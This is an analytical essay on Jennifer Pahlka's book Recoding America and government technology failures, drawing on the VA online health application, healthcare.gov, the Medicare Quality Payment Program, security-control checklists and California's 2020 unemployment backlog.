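# Jennifer Pahlka's "Recoding America": why government fails at technology

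## The book's thesis: government prizes policy and neglects implementation

Jennifer Pahlka's 2023 book *Recoding America* is about why American laws often fail to deliver what they promised to many of the people they should help. Pahlka blames the neglect of implementation, which means everything that turns a law or policy into a working service, from regulations to forms, software and staff. She argues that governments in the United States give their attention and prestige to making policy and leave implementation to people with little status or influence.

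Pahlka, who is not a programmer, studied American Studies and then ran conferences for video game developers. She told Kabaservice (2023), in *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka*, that her skill is translating between technical people and everybody else. In 2010 she founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into government work. She joined the White House in 2013 as deputy chief technology officer, where she helped rescue healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, after its failed launch. She also helped create the United States Digital Service (USDS), a unit that lends technology experts to federal agencies. In 2020 she co-chaired a California task force on the state's backlog of unemployment claims. Her cases come from these jobs and from people she met through them. They are detailed enough to show how a failure came about,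 but because she chose them, they can't show how common such failures are.

### What the thesis rules out

Pahlka says governments have already tried the obvious fixes of more money for technology, more oversight and more rules. In WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2023), she said the evidence was that these weren't working. A new computer system still has to carry out the same complicated policies as the old one. Oversight makes officials more careful about procedure, and new rules go to staff who may already be failing to meet the previous ones.

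Pahlka doesn't think hiring more people is the answer either, at least not by itself. California voters legalized marijuana in 2016 and made hundreds of thousands of people eligible to have old convictions cleared. A year later, she told Kabaservice, only 23 people had applied. Applicants had to collect forms from one part of government, fill in others, file them, go to court, and then take more papers back to the offices that had issued them. Instead of recruiting thousands of volunteer lawyers to help, Code for America wrote a program to search the electronic court files. It ran in about thirty seconds and has found 144,000 eligible convictions, according to *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2023), Alec Stapp's review of the book for the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

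The same approach failed with a 2014 California measure that reduced the penalty for stealing property worth less than $950. Criminal records have no field for the value of the stolen goods, so software can't identify the eligible cases, and applicants have to search paper files for evidence that may not exist. Pahlka concludes that someone who knew the databases should have worked with the people drafting the law.

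Political scientists call what is missing in such cases state capacity, meaning a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. Pahlka told Kabaservice that she thought the phrase appeared nowhere in her book, though it was "absolutely a book that's advocating for state capacity." She worries that people hear the phrase as a call for bigger government. In the marijuana case, designing a process that worked was no one's job, so nobody had neglected a duty. Adding 5,000 lawyers would not have given anyone that job.

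### Why implementers rank low

Kabaservice, discussing the book with Pahlka, traced the attitude to the British civil service, which divided the work of government into the "intellectual" and the "mechanical." Pahlka agreed that the American habit "probably goes back to the Brits." That origin is speculative, but she saw the attitude herself in the White House. Science policy was respectable there, while the political and policy staff considered the delivery of government services a detail that the White House shouldn't bother with. She grants that the White House has good reasons to stay out of day-to-day implementation. In a passage that Stapp quotes, she describes how everyone celebrates when a bill passes and regards the remaining work as merely "operational in nature."

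Implementers' low standing does harm because it cuts off information between them and policymakers. The two groups work in different organizations and places, and at different times. A person designing a form may see that a rule, taken literally, will produce a question nobody can answer. She usually has no way to ask the rule's author whether a looser reading would be acceptable, so she copies the rule into the form.

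Pahlka told WBUR that technology companies rank the work the other way round. Programmers and designers often founded the firm, the product and its users come first, and compliance staff work in support with less power. She said she was not holding these companies up as heroes, and the comparison has weaknesses. Her interviewer, Meghna Chakrabarti, pointed out that airlines also run their customer service on old systems stacked on older ones, and Pahlka agreed. A deeper difference is that company executives hear from users when a product is bad, while legislators hear from voters, who seldom ask about implementation. Pahlka's answer appeals to conscience and leaves these incentives unchanged. She said that good leaders should attend to implementation anyway, and that voters should start asking candidates how they will hire and keep a healthy civil service.

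Evidence for this neglect also comes from outside Pahlka's own experience. In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Nicholas Bednar and David Lewis, who found that presidents have few incentives to build up most agencies and tend to prioritize appointing policy staff over managers and operational staff. The diagnosis is also decades old. In Statecraft's *How to actually implement a policy*, Pahlka praised *Implementation*, a 1973 book by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky about a federal development project in Oakland that failed despite high hopes. As she reads the book, the project failed because policy was separated from implementation.

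### The form that opened only inside the building

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest integrated health system in the country. Marina Nitze became its chief technology officer in 2013. The post had no budget, no employees and no formal authority, according to the Belfer Center's *Improving Veterans’ Digital Experience Across Presidential Administrations*.

Veterans could in principle apply for VA health care online, using a PDF of the department's paper application. In a passage of the book that Stapp quotes, Pahlka explains that the file opened only on a computer with particular outdated versions of Internet Explorer and Acrobat Reader, and only if the user had set Reader to open PDFs by default. The VA's own computers had this setup, so anyone in the building who clicked on the link saw a working form. Matt Cutts, then head of USDS, told Farrell (2018), in *This simple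 technological fix helped veterans get health benefits*, that people outside got an error message telling them to update Acrobat, when they needed an older version.

Few applications arrived online because the form was broken, but VA officials concluded that veterans did not use the internet. Nitze recalls in Statecraft's *How to Salvage the VA* that only eight veterans had ever used the form. That can't be right, since the Belfer Center reports 52,000 online applications for 2015 alone. Cutts said that 8 percent of applicants applied online, which may be the source of Nitze's figure.

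Nitze's team found the fault by trying the form on many computers with common combinations of software. It didn't open in the browser on any of them. According to the Belfer Center, more than 80 percent of visitors had incompatible technology. The team also watched veterans trying to apply, which was a bold step because VA staff believed that the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires clearance for surveys of more than nine people, made it illegal to talk to veterans about their experience.

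One of these veterans, Dominic, was eligible for VA care and had written to President Obama about being unable to get it. He was homeless and unemployed, but good with technology. The team filmed him as he tried twelve times to get care. The website didn't open. At a library he got one page to load, but not the next. When he called the VA, they hung up on him.

The team cut the footage to two and a half minutes and, as Pahlka tells it, made the deputy secretary watch. The timing helped. The VA's inspector general had just reported a backlog of more than 800,000 pending health care applications, and the department planned to require overtime from the staff who typed them in. Nitze says the video proved that some veterans did want to apply online. It also frightened people, because Dominic had never got far enough to join the backlog, and nobody knew how many others were in his position. Nitze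 left the overtime plan alone and won permission to try a simple web form alongside it as a low-risk pilot.

The new form went live in July 2016, and use doubled overnight. More than 120,000 veterans applied online in the first four months, about seven times the monthly rate of the year before. Leah Libresco Sargeant, reviewing the book in the Deseret News, writes that applications rose tenfold. Cutts told Farrell that paper applicants had waited 137 days on average, while half of those using the new form learned within ten minutes whether they were eligible. Nitze now says two million have enrolled through it.

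The form's success caused a crisis because the systems behind it made errors and often needed a human to step in, which staff could manage at low volume but not at more than 500 applications a day. Some VA employees wanted the form shut down. Nitze was told to turn it off but refused, and after a few hectic weeks the two sides fixed the worst of the problems. In a passage Sargeant quotes, Pahlka explains that neither the press nor the department had been able to see the veterans who failed to apply, but everyone could see a pile of unprocessed applications.

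This case is strong evidence for the book's argument. The benefit and the form's purpose stayed the same, and the department had already paid millions for the version that did not open, so a shortage of money for software does not explain the failure. The enrollment figures are weaker evidence because they count online applications, and some of those veterans would otherwise have applied on paper. They also don't measure how much more care anyone received.

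### The concrete boat

Pahlka's other VA story is about "Kevin," as she calls him, a senior technology leader dealing with the Veterans Benefits Management System. The system was so slow that it was almost unusable, but Kevin maintained that it had no latency problem because latency was formally defined as a page taking two minutes to load, and the pages loaded faster than that.

When Pahlka pressed him, he said he had spent his whole career training his team to have no opinion on business requirements, the features or conditions that a government contract obliges the supplier to deliver. "If they ask us to build a concrete boat, we'll build a concrete boat," he explained, because then the team would not be at fault when it sank.

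Pahlka says she felt "gut-punched" by this, but she also writes that Kevin had a point. If he builds what the requirements call for and it fails, he can show that he followed the process. If he objects and changes the plan, he is responsible if it fails. If it works, veterans benefit but his career gains little. In the passage reprinted in Slackfeed's *Recoding America* (2023), Pahlka notes that Kevin kept getting promoted despite angry headlines and furious administration officials. The civil service valued his years of experience and clean record, and it had little ability to judge results.

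Nitze, who did defy an instruction, was a political appointee. She knew from the start that her job would end with the Obama administration, so she had no long VA career to protect. The contrast fits Pahlka's view that one should be angry at the system and not at the people in it. Kevin's account comes from one conversation with one man, under a pseudonym. It doesn't show how many managers think as he does, although the incentives he described apply well beyond him.

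### Is the real cause politics?

Mark P. Mills, a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, disagrees with Pahlka about what holds government back. In *‘Recoding America’ Review*, he argues that politics is a bigger obstacle to efficient government than bureaucratic red tape.

Research on administrative burden, which is the time, effort and stress of learning what government offers and complying with its paperwork, strengthens this objection. Herd and Moynihan (2018) gave *Administrative Burden* the subtitle *Policymaking by Other Means* because a politician who cannot abolish a benefit can make it hard to claim. According to the Niskanen Center's *How administrative burdens undermine public programs* (2023), the two have documented many burdens that officials imposed knowingly. Mert Geyiktepe reports that Don Moynihan, on a Harvard panel with Pahlka, called burdens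 often strategic rather than accidental. If he is right, some terrible forms work as their sponsors intended, and a better designer would not have fixed them.

Pahlka replies that people see intent too readily. She gave WBUR the example of an online application that Californians used for SNAP, the federal food assistance program. It had about 212 questions and did not work on a phone, and library computers timed out after half an hour, often before an applicant could finish. Twenty-three counties shared the form and voted on its contents. Each could add questions, and nobody had the power to say that there were too many, so the form came to look as if someone had designed it to keep people out. One question asked whether the applicant owned a burial plot. For years Pahlka cited it as an example of bad design, until she mentioned it to a federal official who, it turned out, had written the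 regulation behind it. He explained that Congress had told him to assess applicants' assets, and a burial plot is an asset.

A legal scholar writing on the review site Jotwell summarizes Pahlka's argument as saying that procedure can defeat a policy without any "bad guy" on the procedural side. But Pahlka no longer talks as if every harmful rule were innocent. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, a recent interview, she distinguishes rules that accumulated by accident from rules like the new work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, which she calls deliberately designed to make the system work badly. She says voters will have to reject the deliberate ones.

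In the same interview, she conceded a larger point, that every bad rule has a constituency that benefits from it. She used to believe that such a rule would fall once somebody showed how silly it was. Legislators often write detailed procedures because they disagree about what a program is for. One wants to keep people out of emergency rooms, another wants to hold costs down, and both can vote for the rules. This supports a good part of Mills's argument. When legislators disagree about the goal, implementers cannot rescue a law by serving its intent, because it has no single intent.

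People can come to defend an administrative burden they never planned. There is no sign that anyone built the VA's old application to keep veterans out. But when a new one let them through, some employees wanted it gone, because they had come to rely on the old one's failure to limit their workload.

### Laws that never reach implementation

Alec Stapp admires the book and sides with Pahlka, but he thinks her account starts too late, because good implementation can't help a law that cannot pass. He lists five features of American government that let someone block change: two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, a separately elected president, federalism, and "adversarial legalism," the habit of fighting over policy through lawsuits. Together they create what the political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls a "vetocracy."

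Stapp uses energy as his test case. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with large subsidies for clean power. Researchers at Princeton estimated that 80 percent of the law's emissions cuts could be lost unless the country expanded electricity transmission more than twice as fast. A long power line needs approval from federal, state and local officials and rights of way from private landowners, and any of them can refuse. Stapp argues that faster paperwork at a federal agency will not change that. Congress would have to change the law, and Senator Joe Manchin tried to get it to do so. His permitting reform could not go into the climate bill, because that bill avoided the filibuster through a procedure reserved for budgetary matters. He then failed to attach it to a spending bill and to the annual defense bill. Congress did pass some smaller permitting changes in 2023, so reform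 can sometimes get past the veto points.

Pahlka answered in her Statecraft interview, which Stapp helped to conduct, using the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind most federal environmental reviews. She said the law's drafters never asked for a four-year process or a thousand-page document, and one historian of the period thinks they imagined two officials talking for fifteen minutes. Agencies added the rest over decades and came to treat it as law. She accepted that fear of lawsuits drives much of this, and Stapp's figures support her: opponents sued before construction on 28 percent of the major projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. But she thinks agencies defend themselves badly. She would put one person in charge of each project. That person would perfect the parts likely to end up in court, drop the thousands of pages nobody will sue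 over, and take the project through a dozen agencies at the same time instead of one after another.

The TransWest Express transmission project suggests that Pahlka has found a real problem. Officials held weekly and monthly coordination calls for more than five years, and major issues stayed unresolved because every decision needed consensus. A leader with the power to decide could have saved years, but would have had no power to overrule a state that refused a route or to limit who may sue. Stapp's description of implementation as "necessary but not sufficient" therefore still holds despite Pahlka's reply.

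Sitaraman offers a broader rival account. He dates the decline of the American state from around 1970 and lists fifteen causes, including a long national distrust of state power, gridlock in Congress, attacks on bureaucrats by presidents of both parties, and half a century of deregulation, privatization and austerity. Like Pahlka, he cites low regard for administration and excessive procedure, but he treats them as two factors among many. His account conflicts most sharply with Pahlka's over money. He says that agencies are severely underfunded for their missions, and that employment in federal civilian agencies has barely grown since the Eisenhower years while the population has more than doubled.

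Pahlka had already encountered a version of this argument. She told Kabaservice that the left says we are starving government by design, and she allowed that this is sometimes true, but her own complaint was that we are starving government *of* design. The VA's experience supports both views. The agency had spent millions on an application that most of the public could not open. Nitze, a VA official determined to fix the veterans' experience, also says she got nothing done in her first two years because she could not hire a single person or get a single dollar.

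## Waterfall planning and procurement, and the Medicare Quality Payment Program

Nitze's online form for veterans began as a small pilot, and VA staff repaired the systems behind it after real applications exposed the faults. But Pahlka thinks agencies usually settle every detail of their software in advance and find out whether it works only after they have spent most of the money.

### Waterfall and agile development

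Waterfall development means building software in fixed phases (requirements, design, building, testing) without going back to revise an earlier one. Officials or consultants first write down everything the system must do. Designers work from that list, programmers build what the designers drew, and testers compare the result with the list. Pahlka told Statecraft that going back counts as a sin in this method. She likes the internet writer Clay Shirky's description of it as "a pledge by all parties not to learn anything" while they do the work. Users first try the software at the end, in a stage called user acceptance testing. By then, the team has built any mistake in the list into everything that followed.

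Agile development means building software in short cycles. The team builds one small piece, tests it with users, and uses what it learns to decide what to change and build next. A new service can also reach the public in stages. The review site Yelp covered only San Francisco at first and added New York and Los Angeles as it improved. The Internal Revenue Service similarly opened its Direct File tax tool to a small group of taxpayers first. Everyone outside the first group has to wait or use something else. Pahlka admits that the people left out at first can be the most vulnerable, because their cases are often the hardest to write software for.

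### Government as a waterfall

Pahlka also uses the waterfall as a metaphor for government as a whole. A legislature passes a law, an agency turns it into regulations, other staff turn those into contract requirements, and a contractor turns the requirements into a website or a form. The people at the bottom watch users struggle, but they have no regular way to tell the people at the top what went wrong. In Nextgov's *Government has a policy over people problem, civic tech leader argues*, Pahlka calls for something "far more iterative and collaborative," in which implementers no longer sit at the bottom.

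The metaphor describes well how information moves in her cases. The federal official behind the burial plot question seems to have learned only by accident, years later, what his rule had done to the form. Pahlka said on WBUR that he has since told her he may have written the rule the wrong way.

The metaphor is a weaker guide to what government should do instead. A software team can revise its design every two weeks because few people outside the team depend on the old one. Changing a federal statute takes votes in both chambers of Congress, and citizens, companies and courts all rely on it staying the same. Legislators also write detailed instructions to stop officials from doing as they please. Pahlka told Nextgov that giving civil servants more room to interpret their instructions could have some bad consequences, but she thinks the balance has tipped too far toward officials like "Kevin,"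 who would build a concrete boat if asked. Her claim works best for the lower levels of the waterfall, because an agency can often change how it interprets a law, and it can change a form even faster.

### How procurement hardens the pattern

Government hires companies to build much of its software, and procurement, the process of specifying, tendering and buying, tends to lock in waterfall planning. *How to save a billion dollars* (Lewis, 2025) describes the usual course. An agency gets a large budget to replace an old system and awards most of it to one company. The company spends six months or more listing requirements, often without knowing how the old system works or who uses it. It tries to predict every future need so that it won't have to change the contract later, and the list grows to hundreds of pages. The agency signs off on the list and then checks the work against it. Users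 first see the system years later, and their complaints force the company to rebuild parts of it at further cost. Officials have little reason to shorten the list, because budget law makes it hard to return or reallocate unused money.

Pahlka told Statecraft about a big state software project with 6,700 requirements. A contractor succeeds on such a project by checking off the requirements, but none will require that the software work for its users, because that is too vague for a contract. She doesn't think a better contractor would solve the problem, because even an excellent company needs a product owner inside the agency who can decide what an ambiguous rule requires and which features can wait. Without one, the contractor ends up interpreting regulations alone, which Pahlka considers a job for public servants. If the system then fails, the agency can blame the contractor, and the contractor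 can reply that nobody at the agency would make the decisions.

The Social Security Administration's telephone system shows how requirements can keep an agency from correcting a mistake. In 2017 the agency set out to put all its phones on one system. Its team consulted staff, but not users, about the requirements. These assumed custom equipment on the agency's own premises, while the private sector was moving to cheaper services run over the internet. The system opened in December 2023, for the agency's 800 number only, with part of what the contractor had promised, and had cost more than $400 million. In 2024 a small team with a clear product lead tried one of the internet services in a live test and launched it in 48 days. The comparison slightly favors the second team, because the market had matured by then and the agency knew what had gone wrong the first time. But the first contractor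 still had to build the old kind of phone system that its contract described.

### Healthcare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for online marketplaces where people could compare and buy health insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public health insurance programs, had to build one for the states that did not build their own. The site, healthcare.gov, opened on October 1, 2013, and outages began within two hours.

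Pahlka's interviewers at Statecraft said that the site served eight people on its first day, and she repeated the number, but official records show six. ABC News' *Memo Reveals Only 6 People Signed Up for Obamacare on First Day* (2013) took that figure from internal notes, which also recorded 248 enrollments by the end of the second day. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (2017) also reports six in a case study based on 86 interviews and thousands of documents.

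Pahlka told Statecraft that Congress had set the deadline as well. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014. It did not set the October date, though some of the people building the site thought it did. CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay, according to the Inspector General, although the agency had once opened a website for Medicare's drug benefit three weeks late. Some officials feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

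An earlier review by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that CMS spread the work over 60 contracts with 33 companies. CMS awarded 55 of the contracts under existing agreements, which is quicker but limits who can bid. Four companies competed to build the core of the site, and CMS judged only one proposal, from CGI Federal, technically acceptable.

That proposal promised agile development in two-week cycles called sprints, which complicates the claim that waterfall planning caused the failure. The requirements kept changing well into 2013 because officials were still making policy while programmers built the site. CGI Federal's managers said that CMS often changed its mind in the middle of a sprint. A board had to approve the larger changes, and it frequently canceled its meetings. Agile development allows requirements to change but needs testing to make those changes useful, and the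 pieces of the site came together too late for anyone to test the whole site from start to finish.

The project was still a waterfall in Pahlka's wider sense, because policy staff kept handing down decisions and very little of what the technical staff knew changed what was decided above them. CMS received 18 written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013, to little effect. The head of the agency later admitted that CMS had believed it must "build the perfect policy" and had left no time to carry it out.

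Pahlka says that people on the project proposed a staged launch, in which the site would open to one kind of customer while call centers and in-person offices served people with complicated cases. She says their superiors told them this was impossible, so CMS tried to handle every unusual case from the first day. The account of the rejected plan relies on her interview. Her claim that CMS tried to handle every case at launch is overstated, because in August and September 2013 it postponed the Spanish-language site, the small business site and a tool for browsing insurance plans.

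Those late cuts also caused trouble. The company that built the login system had believed that the browsing tool would let visitors see plans without an account, and it blamed the tool's absence for some of the unexpected traffic that overwhelmed its system on October 1. CMS officials later explained that the tool would have required an account anyway. Two years into the work, nobody had noticed that the agency and one of its main contractors had different ideas about how visitors would enter the site.

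### Product managers and project managers

Pahlka's own explanation is that healthcare.gov had no product manager. A product manager decides what a service should do and what to leave out, while a project manager makes sure the agreed work gets done. She says that when she asks for product managers, people in government often assure her they already have good project managers.

The Inspector General's findings support her better on this point than on waterfall planning. The report calls the absence of clear leadership the most critical failing. When investigators asked which division had led the project, staff named four, and several people named posts that nobody held. After the launch, CMS put its own staff and the contractors into a single team and cut the work down to what mattered most, a practice the report calls "ruthless prioritization." The site could handle heavy use within two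 months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrollment period. But a single leader is not quite the same remedy as a product manager, because a strong project manager could have coordinated all 33 companies and still tried to build every feature.

Meghna Chakrabarti, who interviewed Pahlka on WBUR, cited a count of the federal workforce between 2015 and 2020 in which seven of about two million employees had "product manager" or "product management" in their job title. The number of people doing the work was probably higher, since the count misses anyone who did it under another title. Lewis also says that agencies employ very few product managers, while private companies typically have one for each team of engineers.

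Pahlka's example of good product management is the federal website for ordering free COVID tests. She timed herself and ordered hers in eleven seconds. The team chose not to ask about vaccinations, health insurance or the ages of people's children, because the site had to handle enormous traffic and work in more than one language. Medicare, the public health insurance program that mainly covers older Americans, was a harder trial of her idea because paying doctors is much more complicated than mailing tests.

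### The Quality Payment Program

In 2015 Congress passed the Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act (MACRA). Medicare had paid doctors a fee for each test or procedure. Congress wanted to pay them more for good results, so CMS needed a way for doctors to send in data about the quality of their care. The system it built is called the Quality Payment Program.

Doctors already found this kind of reporting maddening. Pahlka told City Journal that many who practiced alone planned to stop taking Medicare patients because they didn't want to pay for new software and retraining. If they had, the law would have worsened the care it was meant to improve.

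Natalie Kates came to CMS with a team from USDS. She told WBUR that she found a large group of contractors and staff writing the policy and the technical requirements at the same time. They had a lot of project management but had given little thought to how doctors would deal with the program. She wanted to start with a single web page that told doctors, in plain language, what to expect. Her main source was a 2,000-page Word document that kept changing.

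It took Kates ten months to get the page published, though a couple of people should have been able to write it in a few hours. When she tried to state the policy simply, she kept running into questions that the 2,000 pages did not answer.

One of the worst problems was the definition of a group. Doctors could take part alone or as members of a group, but the policy defined "group" in nine ways, and the policy team expected doctors to read all nine definitions. Kates thought this would confuse doctors, make the software harder to build and create extra work for administrators. It took her about a hundred hour-long calls to get the nine definitions down to two. Pahlka would have preferred one, and says that technologists who raise such matters are told it is "not your lane." Kates attributes the resistance to the policy team's incentives, which were to be "technically right, not reasonably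 right." The team did have a reason to resist, because doctors' pay depended on which definition they fell under, and merging two definitions could change what someone earned.

Another dispute was over doctors whom Congress had exempted because they see very few Medicare patients. One side wanted to identify them from the previous year's data, so that they would never have to start. The other side wanted every doctor to go through the program for a year, after which CMS would know exactly who fell below the threshold. The second method is more accurate, because patient numbers change from year to year, but it would have put the exempted doctors through the process Congress had excused them from. This example supports Pahlka's argument better than the nine definitions do, because here the most literal reading of the law defeats its purpose.

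Kates came from outside the agency, but Yadira Sanchez was a career official who had been at CMS for 24 years when Pahlka spoke to Statecraft. Sanchez learned about agile development from the team that worked on healthcare.gov, and Pahlka credits her with changing how CMS built the next big system. Much of that change was in how she dealt with contractors. Pahlka says in Mathematica's *Jennifer Pahlka on Government in the Digital Age* (2023) that Sanchez treats them as partners in deciding which requirements matter. They deliver a modest first version early and improve it over time, which usually means a smaller contract at the start.

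The new site opened on schedule on January 1, 2018. WBUR reports that it had no problems at launch and that users found it easy to understand. Pahlka says it also came in under budget, and that people found it so easy that they phoned the call center, thinking they were on the wrong website.

### A good website for a doubtful policy

Launching on time was an achievement for an agency that had failed so publicly a little over four years earlier. But the praise comes largely from people who worked on the program or admire it, and it is for the website, whereas MACRA was supposed to improve patients' care. Doctors can be delighted with a reporting site without changing how they treat patients. It is also unclear how many of the doctors who threatened to leave Medicare would have left.

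If paying doctors for reported quality does not improve care, perhaps because the measures reward good record-keeping more than good medicine, then a well-built site would not fix the policy. Doctors could submit their data somewhat faster and with less confusion, but they would still waste effort collecting it.

Good implementation can still help in such a case. If reporting is easy and care fails to improve, officials can't blame the form and have to look at the policy. Someone in Kates's position will also find contradictions early, because she has to explain the rules to a doctor in one page. Kates had enough influence to get rid of seven definitions, but she couldn't overrule Congress on whether Medicare should pay doctors this way at all.

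### Paying for projects that end

A service like this one needs people to keep changing it after launch, and public budgets fund that work poorly. Pahlka told City Journal that money arrives "in giant chunks that breed mega-projects," though funding could start small so that teams can learn. Her book includes a joke known as Wong's Law: wherever you are in government, a new system that will fix everything is 18 to 24 months away.

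For the Niskanen Center study *The modernization gap*, Bafundo (2026) reviewed all 50 states and drew on interviews with 20 state officials responsible for technology, programs, procurement and budgets. Twenty-two states have a dedicated fund or formal program for modernizing their technology. Some of the funds are permanent, but they generally pay for investments that are expected to end. Bafundo writes that states often find it easier to get millions of dollars to replace an old system than a few thousand to find out why it no longer works. They can pay a company for a new website but struggle to hire the people who would decide what to do with it next. As a system ages, changing it becomes harder and more expensive, so officials put off improvements until the state needs another large project.

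The federal government has a similar fund, the Technology Modernization Fund, with an appropriation of $1.23 billion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Proven IT Modernization Strategies Across the Federal Government*, most of the money spent has gone to a few programs, many of which did not solve the problem of their old systems.

Pahlka has been a senior fellow at both organizations, so neither is an independent check on her argument. Bafundo's count also leaves out ordinary technology budgets and the regular funding that some states give to standing digital teams, such as CODE PA in Pennsylvania and the New Jersey Innovation Authority. Those teams are close to what Pahlka recommends. Comparing their services with those of states that rely on temporary funds would test her view much better than counting the funds.

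## The cascade of rigidity, and pandemic unemployment insurance

The Medicare staff who wanted to put exempt doctors through a year of reporting had chosen the most literal reading of the law. Pahlka thinks hierarchies push officials toward such readings even when a law leaves room for a sensible one. She calls this the cascade of rigidity, in which a flexible rule gets stricter at each level of a hierarchy it passes through. She explains the term in the essay *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), but the idea was already in the book, published a year earlier. The publisher's summary of the book describes lofty goals that "morph unrecognizably as they cascade through a complex hierarchy."

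### How a menu becomes a checklist

Pahlka's clearest example is the Federal Information Security Management Act, which governs how agencies protect their software from hackers. She says the law lists about 300 security measures, known as controls, and lets developers choose the ones that suit their system. A good security chief might pick 25 and put the remaining effort into testing, but she says agencies routinely make their teams implement all 300 before launch.

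In Pahlka's account, the law lets teams use their own judgment, but each office between Congress and the developers issues its own guidance, usually a little more specific than the guidance above it. A team that wants to use its own judgment then needs signatures from several levels of managers, most of whom don't have the technical knowledge to tell whether the 25 controls are the right ones. They do know that whoever signed will take the blame if hackers get in through a gap that a twenty-sixth control would have closed, while nobody takes the blame for months of work on useless controls. Compliance officers, whose job is to be "better safe than sorry," remind the managers of this, and the team ends up having to follow the strictest reading of the guidance.

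Every manager has to accept an exception for it to go ahead. Suppose, in an invented example that is not Pahlka's, that six managers each have an 80 percent chance of accepting one and decide independently. The chance that all six accept is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Real managers influence each other, so one signature may reassure the next person, or one warning may alarm the others. But six people who are each inclined to say yes can still block most exceptions, and a team that expects a refusal will probably stop asking.

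Pahlka says the full checklist can add months or even years to a project. It also takes time away from testing, which she thinks does more for security, so she believes the law as agencies practice it makes their systems less safe. That may well be true for a team with a good security chief, but a team with a bad one might be safer with the checklist. Her essay has no figures on break-ins that would resolve the question.

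### How an example becomes a requirement

A rule can also become rigid without anyone refusing an exception. Raytheon had a contract to build the Air Force's new control software for GPS satellites, but its team couldn't get data from the satellites to the ground stations quickly enough. Matthew Weaver, a government technologist sent to help, saw that a standard internet protocol would work. But the team was sending the data through an enterprise service bus, a bulky piece of software for passing data between different systems, and this took too long.

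Weaver asked why they didn't take it out. According to Kabaservice's interview with Pahlka, Raytheon kept the service bus because the Air Force's request for proposals required it. The Air Force had taken the requirement from its "enterprise architecture," a master plan for its technology. That plan was based on the Defense Department's plan, which was based on a federal one. The federal plan went back to the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, in which Congress told agencies to plan their technology better. A council of chief information officers wrote the plan. They wanted agencies' systems to be able to exchange data, and mentioned the service bus as an example of how to do that.

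Congress never asked for a service bus, and the council never meant to require one. The software was already going out of fashion when the council wrote its plan. Officials at each level saw the service bus in the document they were working from and assumed that somebody above them wanted it. *Recoding America* blames "overzealous interpretations of law, policy, and guidance" and a lack of technical understanding.

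Other teams told Pahlka that they pretend to have a service bus if anybody asks. Raytheon's team couldn't because too many officials were watching. Governments usually respond to a troubled project with more oversight, which in this case made an obvious repair harder. Pahlka adapted the story from Weaver's written account, and it doesn't show how much of the project's long delay came from this component.

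The burial plot question on California's food aid form passed through fewer steps, from Congress to one thorough federal official and then to the counties that shared the form.

### Rules that pile up

In the cascade, a single rule becomes more rigid as it passes down a hierarchy. Rules also accumulate over time, as legislatures and agencies add new ones without removing the old ones. This layering can do damage even if officials read every rule sensibly.

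The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to carry out more than 73,000 pages of statutes and regulations, according to figures Kabaservice quotes from the book. The tax code changed 4,680 times between 2001 and 2012, more than once a day. The agency has been planning since 2000 to replace one of its core computer systems and may do so by 2030. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that New Jersey has 7,119 pages of active rules for unemployment insurance alone. She contrasts this with the Eisenhower administration, which regularly streamlined its procedures through a practice called "work simplification."

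Layering also makes the cascade worse, because a cautious official has more rules to cite when refusing something. California had both problems in 2020, when unemployment claims increased tenfold because of the pandemic.

### California's unemployment backlog

On July 29, 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom set up a task force led by Pahlka and Yolanda Richardson, the state's secretary of government operations. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka 2020) describes what the task force found in six weeks at the department that pays unemployment benefits.

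The day before Pahlka started, the department's director testified that there were about 239,000 claims it hadn't been able to look at. The task force expected to check that number in a couple of days, but Pahlka told WBUR that it took seven weeks and the count came to 1.2 or 1.3 million. Claims could be in several computer systems, a call center's spreadsheet or unopened mail, which the task force proposed to measure by weight. One person had filed 131 claims. More than 730,000 items called "Stop Payment Alert" turned out to be automatic notices that staff could ignore.

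The size of the backlog also depended on what one counted. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (2020) put it at more than 1.6 million in late September, of which about a million were ongoing claims whose payments had stopped and some 600,000 were applications that nobody had processed. Even the smaller number was two and a half times what the director had reported two months earlier. The California State Auditor later found that the department's public dashboards, which counted the backlog in a way the task force had recommended, misrepresented the number of claims with delayed payments.

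The department had built up its technology in layers. It kept its main records in a mainframe database that probably dated from the 1980s. Over the following decades, staff wrote "macros," small programs that imitated a worker typing into the mainframe. In 2013 the department added web pages for its staff, and later a public website. It also bought a separate system for identity checks, which looked almost the same as the staff web pages but kept its own data. Workers told the task force they considered it normal to wait 10 to 20 minutes for a change made in the web pages to reach the mainframe.

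Pahlka points out that the mainframe's code worked well, even though many people blamed COBOL, the decades-old programming language it used. People with simple claims got paid fairly quickly. Problems arose when a claim needed a person to handle it, because the rules had piled up too. The training manual was 800 pages. One claims processor kept telling Marina Nitze, the former VA official, that he wasn't sure of an answer because he was "the new guy." After about the tenth time, she asked how long he had been there. He said 17 years, and explained that the people who really knew the work had been there for 25 or more.

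The state had meanwhile ordered the department to hire about 5,000 people. The new hires needed at least six months to learn to process claims, and experienced processors had to stop their own work to train them. As a result, some tasks took two to five times as long in July as they had in January. The unit that recalculated benefits had gained 515 workers, and the task force found no work for them to do.

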